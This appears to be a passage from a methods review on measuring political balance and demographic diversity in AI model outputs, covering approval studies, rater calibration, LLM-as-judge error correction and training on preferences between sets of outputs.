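The researchers chose 20 issues that depend mainly on values, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, they collected ten questions that ranged from neutral to strongly charged, nearly all from Reddit posts. GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama each answered all 200 questions. For each question, GPT also wrote one answer supporting each side and a "balanced" answer that gave both sides a short paragraph of equal length, bringing the total to 1,600 answers.

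Each participant stated their position on four random issues, read one answer on each, and rated their agreement with seven statements about it, such as "I approve of this AI response". This produced 208,152 ratings. Nobody compared answers or judged a set. The researchers calculated balance afterwards by converting agreement to a score from 0 to 1 and averaging it separately for each side.

| Type of answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
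|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, each side's approval was only six points lower for the balanced answer than for an answer that took its side. The gap was much larger on a few issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their side. Charged questions also lowered approval. The balanced answer was the most neutral of the eight types on 12 of the 20 issues. Liberals approved of the default answers from four of the five models more than conservatives did.

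Grok's answers show why the definition requires more than a small gap. Conservatives and liberals approved of them almost equally, but both groups preferred the balanced answer. A model that argued the conservative side half the time and the liberal side the other half would score 0.605 with conservatives and 0.615 with liberals, almost exactly Grok's scores. Stray and colleagues found that Grok leaned left on some issues and right on others. An average over many answers can therefore look balanced even when few of the individual answers are.

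The averages over all issues are more reliable than those for single issues. About 19 people rated each answer, and about 93 on each side rated each type of answer on each issue. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between the sides has a standard error of about 4 points on one issue and 1 point over all 20. GPT's 12-point gap is clearly real, but a 5-point gap on a single issue could easily be due to chance.

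Participants gave only 4% of the balanced answers a very low average rating, although the hostile media effect would suggest that both sides would resent them. Most participants probably cared less about a randomly assigned issue than Vallone's students did about Beirut. Some still objected to balance itself, including one who rejected an answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". A satisfied reader would agree with that person about what the answer contained but not about what it should contain.

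### What a "bias" question measures

PARETO also tested whether it matters if raters are asked about an answer's fairness, its bias or their approval of it. Five of the seven statements were about the answer: that it was fair, that it was biased against the rater's view, that it included that view, that it summarised the issue well, and that the rater approved of it. Responses to all five were correlated, most of them strongly. The statement about bias had the weakest correlations, which the researchers attribute to it being the only one where agreeing meant criticising the answer.

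Stray and colleagues take this as evidence that the statements measure one underlying attitude, as earlier studies of trust in news had found. This suits their purpose, because the choice of statement hardly affects the results. But it is a problem for measuring bias itself, because a low fairness rating may only mean that the rater disliked the answer.

People rated a one-sided answer in their favour at least as fair as one that presented both sides. On average, fairness ratings were at most 2% lower for balanced answers than for answers that argued the rater's own side. Fairness ratings therefore can't reveal a slant in the rater's favour, and neither can the statement about bias, which covers only bias *against* the rater's view. Comparing approval between the two sides does reveal it, since their approval of a one-sided answer differed by more than 25 points.

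Raters distinguish slightly between fairness and approval, since their approval ratings fell further than their fairness ratings when an answer stopped taking their side. But the difference is small, and they rated all the statements on one screen, so a general liking for the answer could easily have affected every rating.

### Asking which way an answer leans

A question that names a direction may work better. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had 10,007 Americans judge 18 answers each, for a total of 180,126 assessments. The answers came from 24 models and covered 30 political topics. According to Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, respondents said whether an answer was slanted and in which direction, and the researchers averaged these judgments to score each model.

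Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republican respondents saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democratic respondents saw one in the models of seven. The Democrats' answers are more informative because, if perceived slant were only disapproval, Democrats should have had little reason to report a slant toward their own party. However, they reported less slant than Republicans did, so a rater's politics still affects how much slant they see.

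Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted. Hall concludes that Americans seem to want neutral answers, but the same correlation would appear if people called answers unslanted because they liked them. The experiment in which the researchers told models to be neutral is better evidence. Respondents saw less slant in those answers and rated them as better, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

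The two studies got different results for Grok. Respondents judged it the most left-leaning of the major models in the late summer of 2025, but its approval in PARETO was almost even. The studies used different versions of Grok, different questions and different measures, so the results don't show which method is wrong.

A limit on length can also make a model look more partisan than it is in ordinary use, because a very short answer has little room for a second side. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, repeated a test by The Washington Post that counted how often ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments. It did so 62.0% of the time without the newspaper's 30-word limit, and 34.0% of the time without any of the newspaper's standing instructions.

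### Two definitions of neutrality

Hall and colleagues measure perceived slant by asking users, because questions such as whether to abolish the death penalty have no correct answer and users are the people who have to trust the model. The question they ask is easy to understand, and the answers show which way a model should move. But the score is an average over respondents, so it depends on how many belong to each party. It also puts every issue on one left-right scale, while most PARETO participants took a mixture of liberal and conservative positions.

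Equal approval avoids both problems because it groups people by their position on each issue and weights the two sides equally. It also penalises refusals to answer, which can be useless even when they have no slant. Stray and colleagues argue mainly that neutrality exists to keep the trust of people who disagree, and that one source both sides trust is better than a separate source for each. They also appeal to Rawls's idea that people should choose rules without knowing which position in society they will hold.

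Neither measure shows whether an answer is true, since readers can see a slant in a correct answer and both sides can approve of a false one. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from their opponents, which would push models toward accuracy, but they haven't tested this. Both studies mostly avoided the problem by choosing questions about values. Hall argues that when the evidence is overwhelming, a model's answer should make that clear even if some users find it biased.

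Critics of formal equality object that treating a powerful side and a weak side the same preserves the imbalance between them. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval already gives a minority more weight than its size would, and that people often disagree about which side has more power.

Someone also has to decide which positions count as sides. The researchers suggest choosing a fixed number of positions so that every large enough group of like-minded people has one that represents it. With five positions, a group would need to make up a fifth of the population to be sure of representation. A view held by 15% might get no paragraph in the answer, and its supporters' disapproval wouldn't count against the answer's neutrality.

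## Ways to collect ratings of a set

A developer can ask people to rate a set of outputs in several ways. The quickest is to ask for one score for the whole set. The slowest is to have people label each output separately and use software to combine the labels. Slower methods rely less on the rater's overall impression, but the developer has to decide beforehand what to look for.

| Procedure | What the rater does | Error it removes | Error that remains | Cost |
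|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Gives a set a percentage or a rating from 1 to 5 | None | Rescaling, personal standards, striking items | One look per set |
| Side by side | Picks the set with more of a stated property | Rescaling and personal standards, if they affect both sets alike | Mistakes between similar sets | Rises with every pair of models |
| Counting first | Counts the kinds in each set, then picks | Much of the distraction from other attributes | Unevenness between kinds | About 32 seconds for two sets of eight pictures |
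| Sorting | Groups outputs that express the same idea | Dependence on an overall impression | Different ideas of what counts as the same | Comparing every output with the groups so far |
| Item-level labelling | Classifies one output at a time | Errors in estimating shares | Wrong labels, unlisted attributes | One judgment per output and rater |

### One score, and what averaging can fix

Pathologists often estimate by eye what percentage of a tumour's cells a stain has coloured, which indicates how fast the tumour is growing. *A methodology to ensure and improve accuracy of Ki67 labelling index estimation* (Laurinavicius, Plancoulaine and colleagues, 2014) compared such estimates with counts on 164 images of breast tumours. For 30 of the images, three people independently marked the stained and unstained cells inside a grid of small frames. Their counts for the same image had an average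 standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 10.9 for five pathologists' estimates. Counting took about half an hour per image.

Across the 164 images, the counts showed an average of 40.2% stained cells, while the five pathologists' estimates averaged 24.3%, 31.6%, 37.7%, 43.4% and 44.1%. Each pathologist's random errors would mostly cancel over that many images, so the differences come mainly from personal tendencies to consistently estimate high or low. Asking more people can reduce the effect of these tendencies, but asking the same person about more images can't remove them.

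Suppose that raters share a bias b, and that their individual errors are independent with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average of k raters is then

$$E\left[(\bar{x}_k - p)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

where p is the true share. More raters shrink only the second term. The log-odds model with a slope of 0.6 turns a true share of 6% into an estimate of 16%, a bias of ten points. If all raters have that bias and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 10.9 points, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is 14.8 points for one rater, 11.1 for five and 10.1 for a hundred. Hiring the last 95 raters improves the estimate by one point.

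The five pathologists averaged 36.2%, four points below the count. They may share a bias, but another five might have been right on average, because individual averages varied enough to give a standard error of 3.7 points for a group of five.

Counting doesn't always improve agreement. *How Reliable Is Ki-67 Immunohistochemistry in Grade 2 Breast Carcinomas?*, a Swiss quality check, found no less disagreement with careful counting than with quick estimates. Agreeing on which cells to treat as stained, and on where and how to count them, didn't reduce disagreement either. By contrast, *Interobserver Variability in Ki-67 Index Assessment of Gastroenteropancreatic Neuroendocrine Neoplasms* reports almost perfect agreement among four observers, two who estimated and two who counted (an intraclass correlation of 0.993 over 41 tumours).

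The range of cases being rated can explain part of such a contrast. In the Swiss study, kappa was 0.56–0.72 for ten tumours of all grades but only 0.17–0.49 for the five of intermediate grade. Raters of model outputs may likewise agree well on a mix of all-male and balanced sets but poorly on the moderately skewed sets that an auditor most needs to judge.

### Two sets side by side

In a side-by-side comparison, the rater sees two sets and picks the one with, for example, the larger share of women. Rescaling keeps the two shares in order, so the rater may badly misjudge both and still answer correctly. The same is true of any curve from true to perceived shares that always rises, so the developer doesn't need to know its shape. It also doesn't matter if one rater would call a set "fairly diverse" and another would call it "very diverse".

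This protection works only if the same curve applies to both sets. Suppose 40% of the people in one set are women, and their bright clothes make each woman count one and a half times as much as each man in the rater's impression. The perceived ratio of women to men rises from 2:3 to 1:1, so the set seems to be half women. It then seems to have a larger share of women than a set that is 45% women and in which nobody stands out.

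The protection can also fail when raters are asked which set is closer to a target. Suppose the target is 16% women, to match their share of engineers, and the two sets contain 6% and 20% women. The second set is closer, but a rater with a slope of 0.6 and a fixed point of 50% sees 16% and 30%, and concludes that the first set matches the target exactly. It would be safer to ask only which set has more women, or to estimate both shares another way and then compare them with the target.

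Asking raters to compare a share with a number can also distort their estimate of it. Garcia‐Marques and Fernandes (2023), in *Perceptual anchoring effects*, showed 75 students images in which 20–80% of the items had some feature, such as windows in a building that were lit. The students first said whether the percentage was above or below a number they had been told was random, and then estimated the percentage. The number affected both answers, and higher numbers led to higher estimates. The effect was strongest when the true share was near 50%. Asking "Are more or fewer than 16% of these engineers women?" could therefore pull the rater's next estimate toward 16%.

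Even if raters compare two sets perfectly, they judge only the outputs they see, and another sample from the same models could favor the other model. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) had raters compare five different pairs of summaries for each of 100 news articles, with one summary in each pair from each of two models. Raters picked the same model only 46% of the time. Sets should vary less from draw to draw than single summaries, but a developer still needs several pairs of sets for each prompt.

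Ghosh and colleagues also propose a way to choose which prompts to send to raters. For each prompt, they measure how similar each of the two models' outputs are to one another, take the higher of the two figures, and subtract the similarity between the two models' outputs. A low result means the models are hard to tell apart on that prompt. Dropping such prompts saves money, but it makes the models look more different than they are in ordinary use.

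### Counting and sorting

Image raters judged the reference sets of flowers more accurately when they counted the kinds in each set before comparing the sets. A developer who also cares about evenness can ask raters for the number of pictures of each kind, such as "four red, two yellow, two white", and calculate the Simpson index or entropy from the answer. This takes longer and is close to having raters label every picture.

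Sorting texts into groups works well when nobody knows the categories in advance, and it has exposed a model that repeats itself. To keep strict and lenient annotators from distorting a comparison of two models, a developer can shuffle both models' answers together, hide which model wrote each one, and have each annotator sort the full set. The developer then counts, for each model, the groups that contain at least one of its answers.

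### Labelling each output

In item-level labelling, the rater sees one output at a time and chooses a category from a list, which should include "can't tell". Software then computes the shares, so the rater never has to estimate them. Rescaling and memory for earlier outputs should therefore no longer matter much, but wrong labels still affect the result.

Two numbers describe the errors. Sensitivity is the fraction of pictures of women that the labeller correctly labels as women, and specificity is the fraction of the other pictures that the labeller correctly labels as not showing women. If both are 90% and 10 of 100 pictures show women, the labeller finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly adds 9 of the other 90. The observed share is 18%, almost twice the true one. In general,

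$$q = \text{Se}\cdot p + (1-\text{Sp})(1-p)$$

where q is the observed share, p the true share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{q + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1} = \frac{0.18 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.10$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation.

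The correction makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.8 increases random error by a quarter, so with 96 outputs, a margin of 7.7 points around the observed 18% becomes 9.6 points around the corrected 10%. If sensitivity and specificity were both 70%, the correction would multiply the margin by 2.5. The error rates are also estimates. Gupta and Brown checked 50 of their face classifier's labels and found 48 correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy from 86% to 99.5%.

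The formula also works only for averages over many outputs. If the labeller finds no women in a set of eight, the corrected share is an impossible −12.5%. Someone who wants to know the makeup of a single set needs better labels, such as the majority choice of several people.

A labeller that misses most cases is harder to correct for. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in an automated transaction agent. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a true rate from that. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases, the true rate might be 29–56%. This range is a rough illustration, because the researchers measured the judge's sensitivity across kinds of failure, not individual conversation turns. Similarly, if a classifier that rarely recognises wheelchairs found none in 400 pictures, that would be very weak evidence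 that the pictures contained none.

Labelling every picture can take less time than judging pictures side by side. The full design that Albuquerque and colleagues used to compare five image models would take 43,000 side-by-side judgments, or about 380 hours at 32 seconds each. Having five people label each of the 8,600 pictures from the same models and prompts would take about 60 hours if each label took five seconds. A sixth model would add 1,720 pictures to label, whereas the side-by-side design would require comparing it with all five earlier models.

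### When error rates don't carry over

The correction assumes that the labeller makes errors at the same rates on new material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption in a study of reviews of scientific papers. A language model judged whether points from two reviewers were similar. In checks, its sensitivity was 87.1% (61 of 70 pairs) and its specificity was 96.8% (91 of 94). The researchers applied those rates to 65,704 pairs, including some in which both points came from human reviewers, although the checks had included no such pairs. They call the assumption plausible but untested.

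Suppose a classifier detects women with 90% sensitivity in pictures from two image models. Its specificity is 95% for model A but 85% for model B, which draws more men with long hair. Women make up 20% of A's pictures and 15% of B's, but the classifier reports 22% for A and 26% for B. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives 20% and 25%, so B still appears to draw more women, and the gap widens from 4 to 5 percentage points.

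Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme reversal with real data. Gemma 3 answered biology questions correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5, but an AI judge's uncorrected grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

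Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake but left an interval more than 100 points wide. A better method takes the average of people's labels for a sample of one model's answers, then adjusts it using the difference between the judge's grades for that sample and for all the test answers. It put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, three times the true difference. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to use the same rates for all of them. An auditor of image models can do this by having people label a random sample of each model's pictures.

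### Calibrating estimates with reference sets

Reference sets can correct direct estimates in much the same way. The rater first judges sets with known shares, spread over the whole range. The developer fits the log-odds model to find the rater's slope γ and fixed point p₀, and then reverses it for new estimates:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{\gamma}\left[\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} - (1-\gamma)\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right]$$

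With a slope of 0.6 and a fixed point of 50%, the correction changes an estimate of 21% to 10%. Like the correction for labels, it enlarges random error, in this case because it divides that error by the slope. It also requires enough reference sets to estimate each rater's slope well.

If the rater behaves differently on the new sets, the correction can make a good estimate worse. For example, someone who judged the reference sets at a glance might count the women in the new sets, and the correction would then change an accurate answer of 10% to 2.5%. The same problem could arise with a new attribute, a larger grid, or pictures of people who are harder to classify.

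The relation can also be fitted the other way round, to predict the true share directly from the estimate. This works well if the new sets have about the same mix of shares as the reference sets. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared the two approaches for AI judges while varying the true rate. A correction based on sensitivity and specificity had almost no bias. Direct calibration of the judge's scores was off by 14 points when 30% of the calibration examples were positive, and by the same amount in the opposite direction when 70% were. It was much more precise, however, when its assumptions held. An auditor who uses mostly balanced reference sets to audit heavily skewed models has reason to prefer the log-odds fit.

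In the tumour study, calibrating the image-analysis software brought its estimates closer to the counts. With default settings, the software estimated the average share of stained cells at 25.9%, compared with 40.2% from the counts. Adjusting the settings until the results looked right raised the estimate to 31.1%, and adjusting them to match the counts raised it to 36.5%. The software still overestimated small shares and underestimated large ones, so Laurinavicius and colleagues applied a further statistical correction. With the corrected figures, 5–7% of the images fell on the wrong side of a medical cut-off, compared with 11–18% for figures based on the pathologists' median estimate. All the images came from one centre, so another laboratory would have to repeat the calibration.

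The best reference sets for model outputs probably come from the model under study. A developer can have several people label a few hundred of the model's pictures, then assemble sets with chosen shares of each label. Hiding some of these among the real sets would show whether raters are still calibrated halfway through the work.

### Counts on the screen

*Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates varied images and shows the user how they are labelled and counted. The user enters a prompt and names an attribute, such as age. A language model suggests categories, which the user can change. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, assigns each image to the closest category, and a bar chart shows the counts. Pointing at a bar highlights the images in it.

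In a study with 20 people, participants produced more varied pictures with the tool than by rewriting prompts alone, with spread scores of 0.65 and 0.45. The study measured how well people could change a set and didn't test how accurately they could judge one. The tool's counts were sometimes wrong. In an earlier trial, one participant noticed that the chart kept listing most of the frogs as green when they weren't, and suspected that the grass was the cause. Choosing the closest category also gives every image a label, even if none fits.

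That participant could spot the mistake because the pictures were next to the chart. With hundreds of pictures, few users would check. A displayed count could also influence the user's estimate, much as the random numbers influenced the students. A developer who wants the user's estimate as an independent check can ask for it before showing the chart.

### Comparing answers to Mary and John

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a language model to look for bias that appears only across many answers. They gave chatbots the same request from users with different names, such as Mary and John. GPT-4o then read two answers without being told which user had received which. It judged whether giving the first to a woman and the second to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would, or whether neither would. It judged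 every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first answer. The design includes a target distribution, in which the answers are equally likely whatever the name.

One user had asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot chooses between the two at random, a quarter of the pairs will give the woman education and the man engineering, which looks like bias, and another quarter will do the opposite. The researchers therefore subtract the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this case. The subtraction doesn't correct for stereotypes that the judge misses, but it does cancel false alarms that are equally common in both directions, so the researchers don't need to know the judge's specificity.

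Hiding the names changed GPT-4o's judgments. When the researchers told it who had received which answer, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often still did so after they swapped the names.

The net rate for gender was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats for every model tested, but above 2% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on requests to write a story. Raters would have to read thousands of pairs to notice a rate of 0.1%.

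To check GPT-4o, the researchers asked a varied group of people to judge pairs of answers to public prompts.

| What GPT-4o judged | Correlation with people's average rating | Same direction as people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian–White stereotypes | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black–White stereotypes | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic–White stereotypes | 0.34 | 42% |
| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
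| Which answer uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

The results support using the model in place of raters for gender stereotypes but not for Hispanic–White stereotypes. The 0.86 correlation comes from 50 pairs that the researchers chose to cover the full range of GPT-4o's ratings, whereas almost all pairs in ordinary chats show no stereotype. It is therefore little evidence of how accurately the model measures a rate below 0.1%. People also aren't always right when they disagree with the model, since they may not know, for instance, that one list of software is more specialised than another.

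### Language models as counters

A language model can also read a whole set and report the totals. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in 12 comparisons of open-weight models, which had to count similar records scattered through passages of different lengths. When models answered without reasoning first, their median rate of exactly correct counts across the comparisons in short passages was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Letting the models reason first raised accuracy by 28–63 percentage points, averaged over all the lengths and counts tested.

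Models that reason list the records one by one, and they can make a mistake at each step. If a model misses each record 2% of the time, independently, it gets a total of twenty exactly right only 67% of the time. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asked models to count identical items and found no median gain from reasoning across 77 matched pairs, possibly because a model can list distinct records by their content but cannot tell identical items apart. Near-copies of one answer may therefore be harder to count than different stories, which should be more like the records.

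*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task closer to an audit, where they had to classify many short texts and answer questions about the totals. GPT-5 scored 86 out of 100 when the texts filled about 8,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process) and 46 when they filled 128,000. Giving the models the correct label for every text raised scores by only 1–11 points. The models could mostly classify the texts but had more trouble finding and adding up the information they needed.

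*Oolong* is stricter than most audits, though. An answer that is off by five earns only 24% of the credit, whatever the total. Among 2,000 messages, an error of five changes the share by a quarter of a percentage point, which is too small to matter in an audit. So a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's estimated shares are far off. The models in these tests are also older or smaller than the best ones of late 2026, which probably count better.

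An easy way to avoid the problem is to have the model label each output in a separate request, then count the labels with ordinary code. Counting distinct kinds is slightly harder, because two batches with five distinct ideas each may contain anywhere from five to ten between them. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small separate record, attached to the model, that tracks the distinct items seen and can merge results from different batches. On 174 test items, this method beat direct reading by 63 points with one model and 56 with another. The system still has to determine when two items are the same, which is the difficult part for stories or arguments.

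### Attributes that nobody listed

Raters who label outputs record only the attributes on the list. For example, a set of images of engineers might show equal numbers of women and men but place every woman behind a man. The gender labels would look perfectly balanced, but someone who looks at the whole set may notice the pattern at once. Similarly, someone who reads eight stories with different settings may notice that they all end with a reconciliation.

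People come up with attributes that a developer might not expect. When asked only for a variety of birds, Varif.ai's users chose to vary beak length, wingspan and season. In an early interview, one participant complained that pictures of architecturally varied community centres all showed much the same activities.

Language models can help with this search, though people still have to say whether a difference matters to them. Eloundou and colleagues showed GPT-4o seven prompts at a time, with answers to both groups of users, and asked for consistent differences in at most six words, such as "uses simpler language". The model then labelled a large collection of answers for each proposed difference, and the researchers kept the differences that were statistically significant. Some of the differences were too subtle for people to notice. In one example, GPT-4o labelled one of two answers with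 certainty as using simpler language, while 55% of people's preferences were for the other.

A holistic rating is also the right measure when the goal is to learn people's impressions. If a company wants to know whether customers will find a page of pictures repetitive, it needs their opinion, and a count of colours can only help to explain that opinion. Holistic ratings are also right for finding out whether people on opposite sides of a political issue approve of an answer.

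An open question such as "What do these have in common?" is more useful than a score for finding attributes the developer hasn't listed. The developer can then turn the answers into categories, but should apply them to fresh outputs, because the pictures in a small set can share an attribute by chance. Suppose a model's pictures vary in ten independent ways, each with two equally common values. A set of eight pictures has a 52% chance of splitting 7–1 or 8–0 in at least one of these ways, and an observant rater will notice the pattern.

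## Training a model on comparisons of sets

Developers can train a model on preferences between whole sets of outputs, much as they do with single responses. In two experiments from 2024, this made generated random numbers more uniform and generated pictures of people more balanced. The researchers built the preferred sets themselves, so the experiments show that this training can work with good labels, but they didn't test whether raters can provide such labels.

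### From a preferred set to a training signal

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more likely the model has become to produce it since training began. Training raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's.

Wang and colleagues extended DPO to sets with a method called mDPO, which replaces the score of one response with the average score of its set:

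$$m = \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{\pi(y_i^{+})}{\pi_0(y_i^{+})} - \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{\pi(y_j^{-})}{\pi_0(y_j^{-})}, \qquad \text{loss} = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. The plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected sets, and k is the number of responses in each. With k = 1, this is ordinary DPO.

Suppose again that only the doctor's gender matters. If women make up a share s⁺ of the preferred set and s⁻ of the rejected one, a little algebra reduces the margin to

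$$m = \beta\,(s^{+}-s^{-})\,\Delta$$

where Δ is how far training has moved the log-odds that the model draws a woman. If the preferred set is half women and the rejected set is all men, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows. Nothing in the formula marks an even split as the place to stop, so enough training on such pairs alone would give a model that draws only women. An average of single scores can favour women over men, but it can't favour a mixture over both.

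In practice, other things limit how far training pushes the model. For the random numbers, Wang and colleagues added a term that rewards the model for giving the preferred responses high probability. On its own, that term is highest when the model's shares match those of the preferred sets. A developer can also stop training early or collect new comparisons from the updated model. Once that model is balanced, its sets lean each way equally often, so the new comparisons don't push it in either direction overall.

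PopAlign, the method of Li and colleagues, starts from nearly the same objective. Scoring a whole set at once is expensive for an image model that makes each picture by removing noise in many small steps. They therefore derived a bound that lets them train on one picture and one step at a time:

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1+e^{-s\,b\,(\ell-\mu)}\right)$$

In this formula, ℓ is the logarithm of the picture's probability ratio at that step, μ is an average of such values, and b is a constant. The sign s is +1 for a picture from a preferred set and −1 for one from a rejected set. Once every picture has its sign, the objective no longer depends on which pictures appeared together, so shuffling the pictures among all the preferred sets for a prompt would not change it.

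In the simple case with two genders, this version does have a stopping point. If μ can take whatever value fits best, the loss is lowest when

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{b}\left[\log\frac{s^{+}}{1-s^{+}} - \log\frac{s^{-}}{1-s^{-}}\right]$$

If the rejected sets match the starting model and b is 1, the model ends up with the same shares as the preferred sets. If b is 2, a model that starts at 6% women and trains on preferred sets that are half women stops at 20%. Li and colleagues also found that a larger constant left more imbalance, but their constant applies to single denoising steps and is on a different scale from b.

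### Credit within a set

Neither method identifies the picture that made a set better. If a set of five men and one woman beats a set of six men, mDPO raises the probability of each man in the winning set as strongly as that of the woman. It also lowers the probability of each man in the losing set, so the net effect is one increase for women and one decrease for men. This is the right direction, but the net effect is much smaller than the increases and decreases that cancel out. Similarly, a repeated joke in a winning set becomes more probable by as much as the joke that made the set varied, unless the losing sets also contain the repeated joke.

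Scoring many overlapping sets can distinguish responses that add variety from those that repeat others. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) draws several responses to one prompt and forms smaller sets from them. Each response's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all the sets. Suppose three of four correct answers use one strategy and the fourth uses another. A pair scores 2 if its strategies differ and 1 if they match, so the six possible pairs average 1.5. Every pair with the fourth answer scores 2, so that answer's credit is +0.5. Each of the other answers is in one pair that scores 2 and two that score 1, so its credit is −0.17.

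Orney and colleagues have a language model group the answers by strategy, so scoring more sets takes little extra work. Raters would have to judge six pairs in each set of four to produce the same signal, and eight responses form 70 such sets.

### Results with constructed sets

Wang and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B, a language model that had strongly favoured the number 7, to pick random whole numbers from a range. They used about 3,000 pairs of sets and then compared models on 100 test prompts. The mDPO model's choices were more uniform than the DPO model's on 80% of the prompts. A variant that trains the margin toward a fixed value made more uniform choices than its single-response version on 95%.

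They also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures of 40 occupations and tested it on ten others. The table shows the Simpson index for gender as the gender split that would produce it if every occupation were equally skewed.

| Training | Simpson index, gender | Equivalent split | Simpson index, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 94–6 | 0.124 |
| DPO, one picture from each set | 0.283 | 83–17 | 0.447 |
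| Fine-tuning on the preferred pictures only | 0.318 | 80–20 | 0.454 |
| mDPO, six pictures from each set | 0.353 | 77–23 | 0.516 |

The highest possible values are 0.5 for two genders and 0.67 for the three races. All three methods made a large difference, but mDPO did only slightly better than imitating the preferred pictures. Its lead of 0.035 for gender could be partly luck, because the test used only ten occupations.

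Li and colleagues tested PopAlign on SDXL with 100 new prompts and 100 pictures per prompt. The gender discrepancy fell from 0.417 to 0.184, which is equivalent to a gender split changing from about 80–20 to 63–37. The race discrepancy fell from 0.666 to 0.258. Fine-tuning on the preferred pictures reduced the gender discrepancy only to 0.307. It also lowered an automatic quality score from 25.2 to 21.6, while PopAlign raised the score to 25.9.

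### Who chose the preferred sets

The researchers built these sets without asking raters to choose among them. For the random numbers, the preferred sets came from a uniform distribution and the rejected ones from uneven distributions. For the occupations, Wang and colleagues built the preferred sets by requesting one picture for each combination of two genders and three races, and used pictures from the original model as the rejected sets. Li and colleagues added words such as "Asian male" or "female" to neutral prompts, then used a classifier to drop pictures that didn't match.

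A model that draws women 6% of the time produces at least two women in a set of five only 3% of the time, so raters would rarely have a balanced set to prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports the same difficulty with text. Standard training methods struggled to learn some human values from a varied preference dataset because the responses were too alike. All the methods tested did better with responses designed to differ from one another.

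Constructed sets also make the single-response comparison hard to interpret. Suppose women appear in half the pictures in the preferred sets and 6% of those in the rejected sets, and training takes one random picture from each. When one picture shows a woman and the other a man, the picture of the woman is the preferred one 94% of the time. A person shown the same two pictures would normally have no preference. The DPO models therefore had information that ordinary ratings of single pictures lack, which helps explain why they improved so much. Because the experiments compare two ways of using constructed sets, they don't test human ratings of sets against human ratings of single pictures.

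Training a model on real ratings of single pictures can still change the shares in its output as a by-product. Li and colleagues tested a public version of SDXL that other researchers had trained on such ratings. Its gender discrepancy was 0.294, compared with 0.417 for the original, but its race discrepancy had hardly changed.

People did judge PopAlign's finished pictures. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared each pair of sets, one of five pictures from SDXL and one of five from PopAlign. They chose the set that was more "diverse and fair in terms of identity representation", or called the two equal, and answered a separate question about quality. They generally rated PopAlign's sets as more diverse and fair, and saw little difference in quality.

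This supports the measurements from classifiers, but sets of five are too small to show the difference reliably. If SDXL's shares were 80–20 and PopAlign's 63–37 for every prompt, someone who counted without error would find PopAlign's set closer to even in 51% of comparisons, SDXL's closer in 17%, and a tie in the rest. The instructions also told workers to consider colour and subject matter along with race and gender, so some may have favoured sets for variety unrelated to bias.

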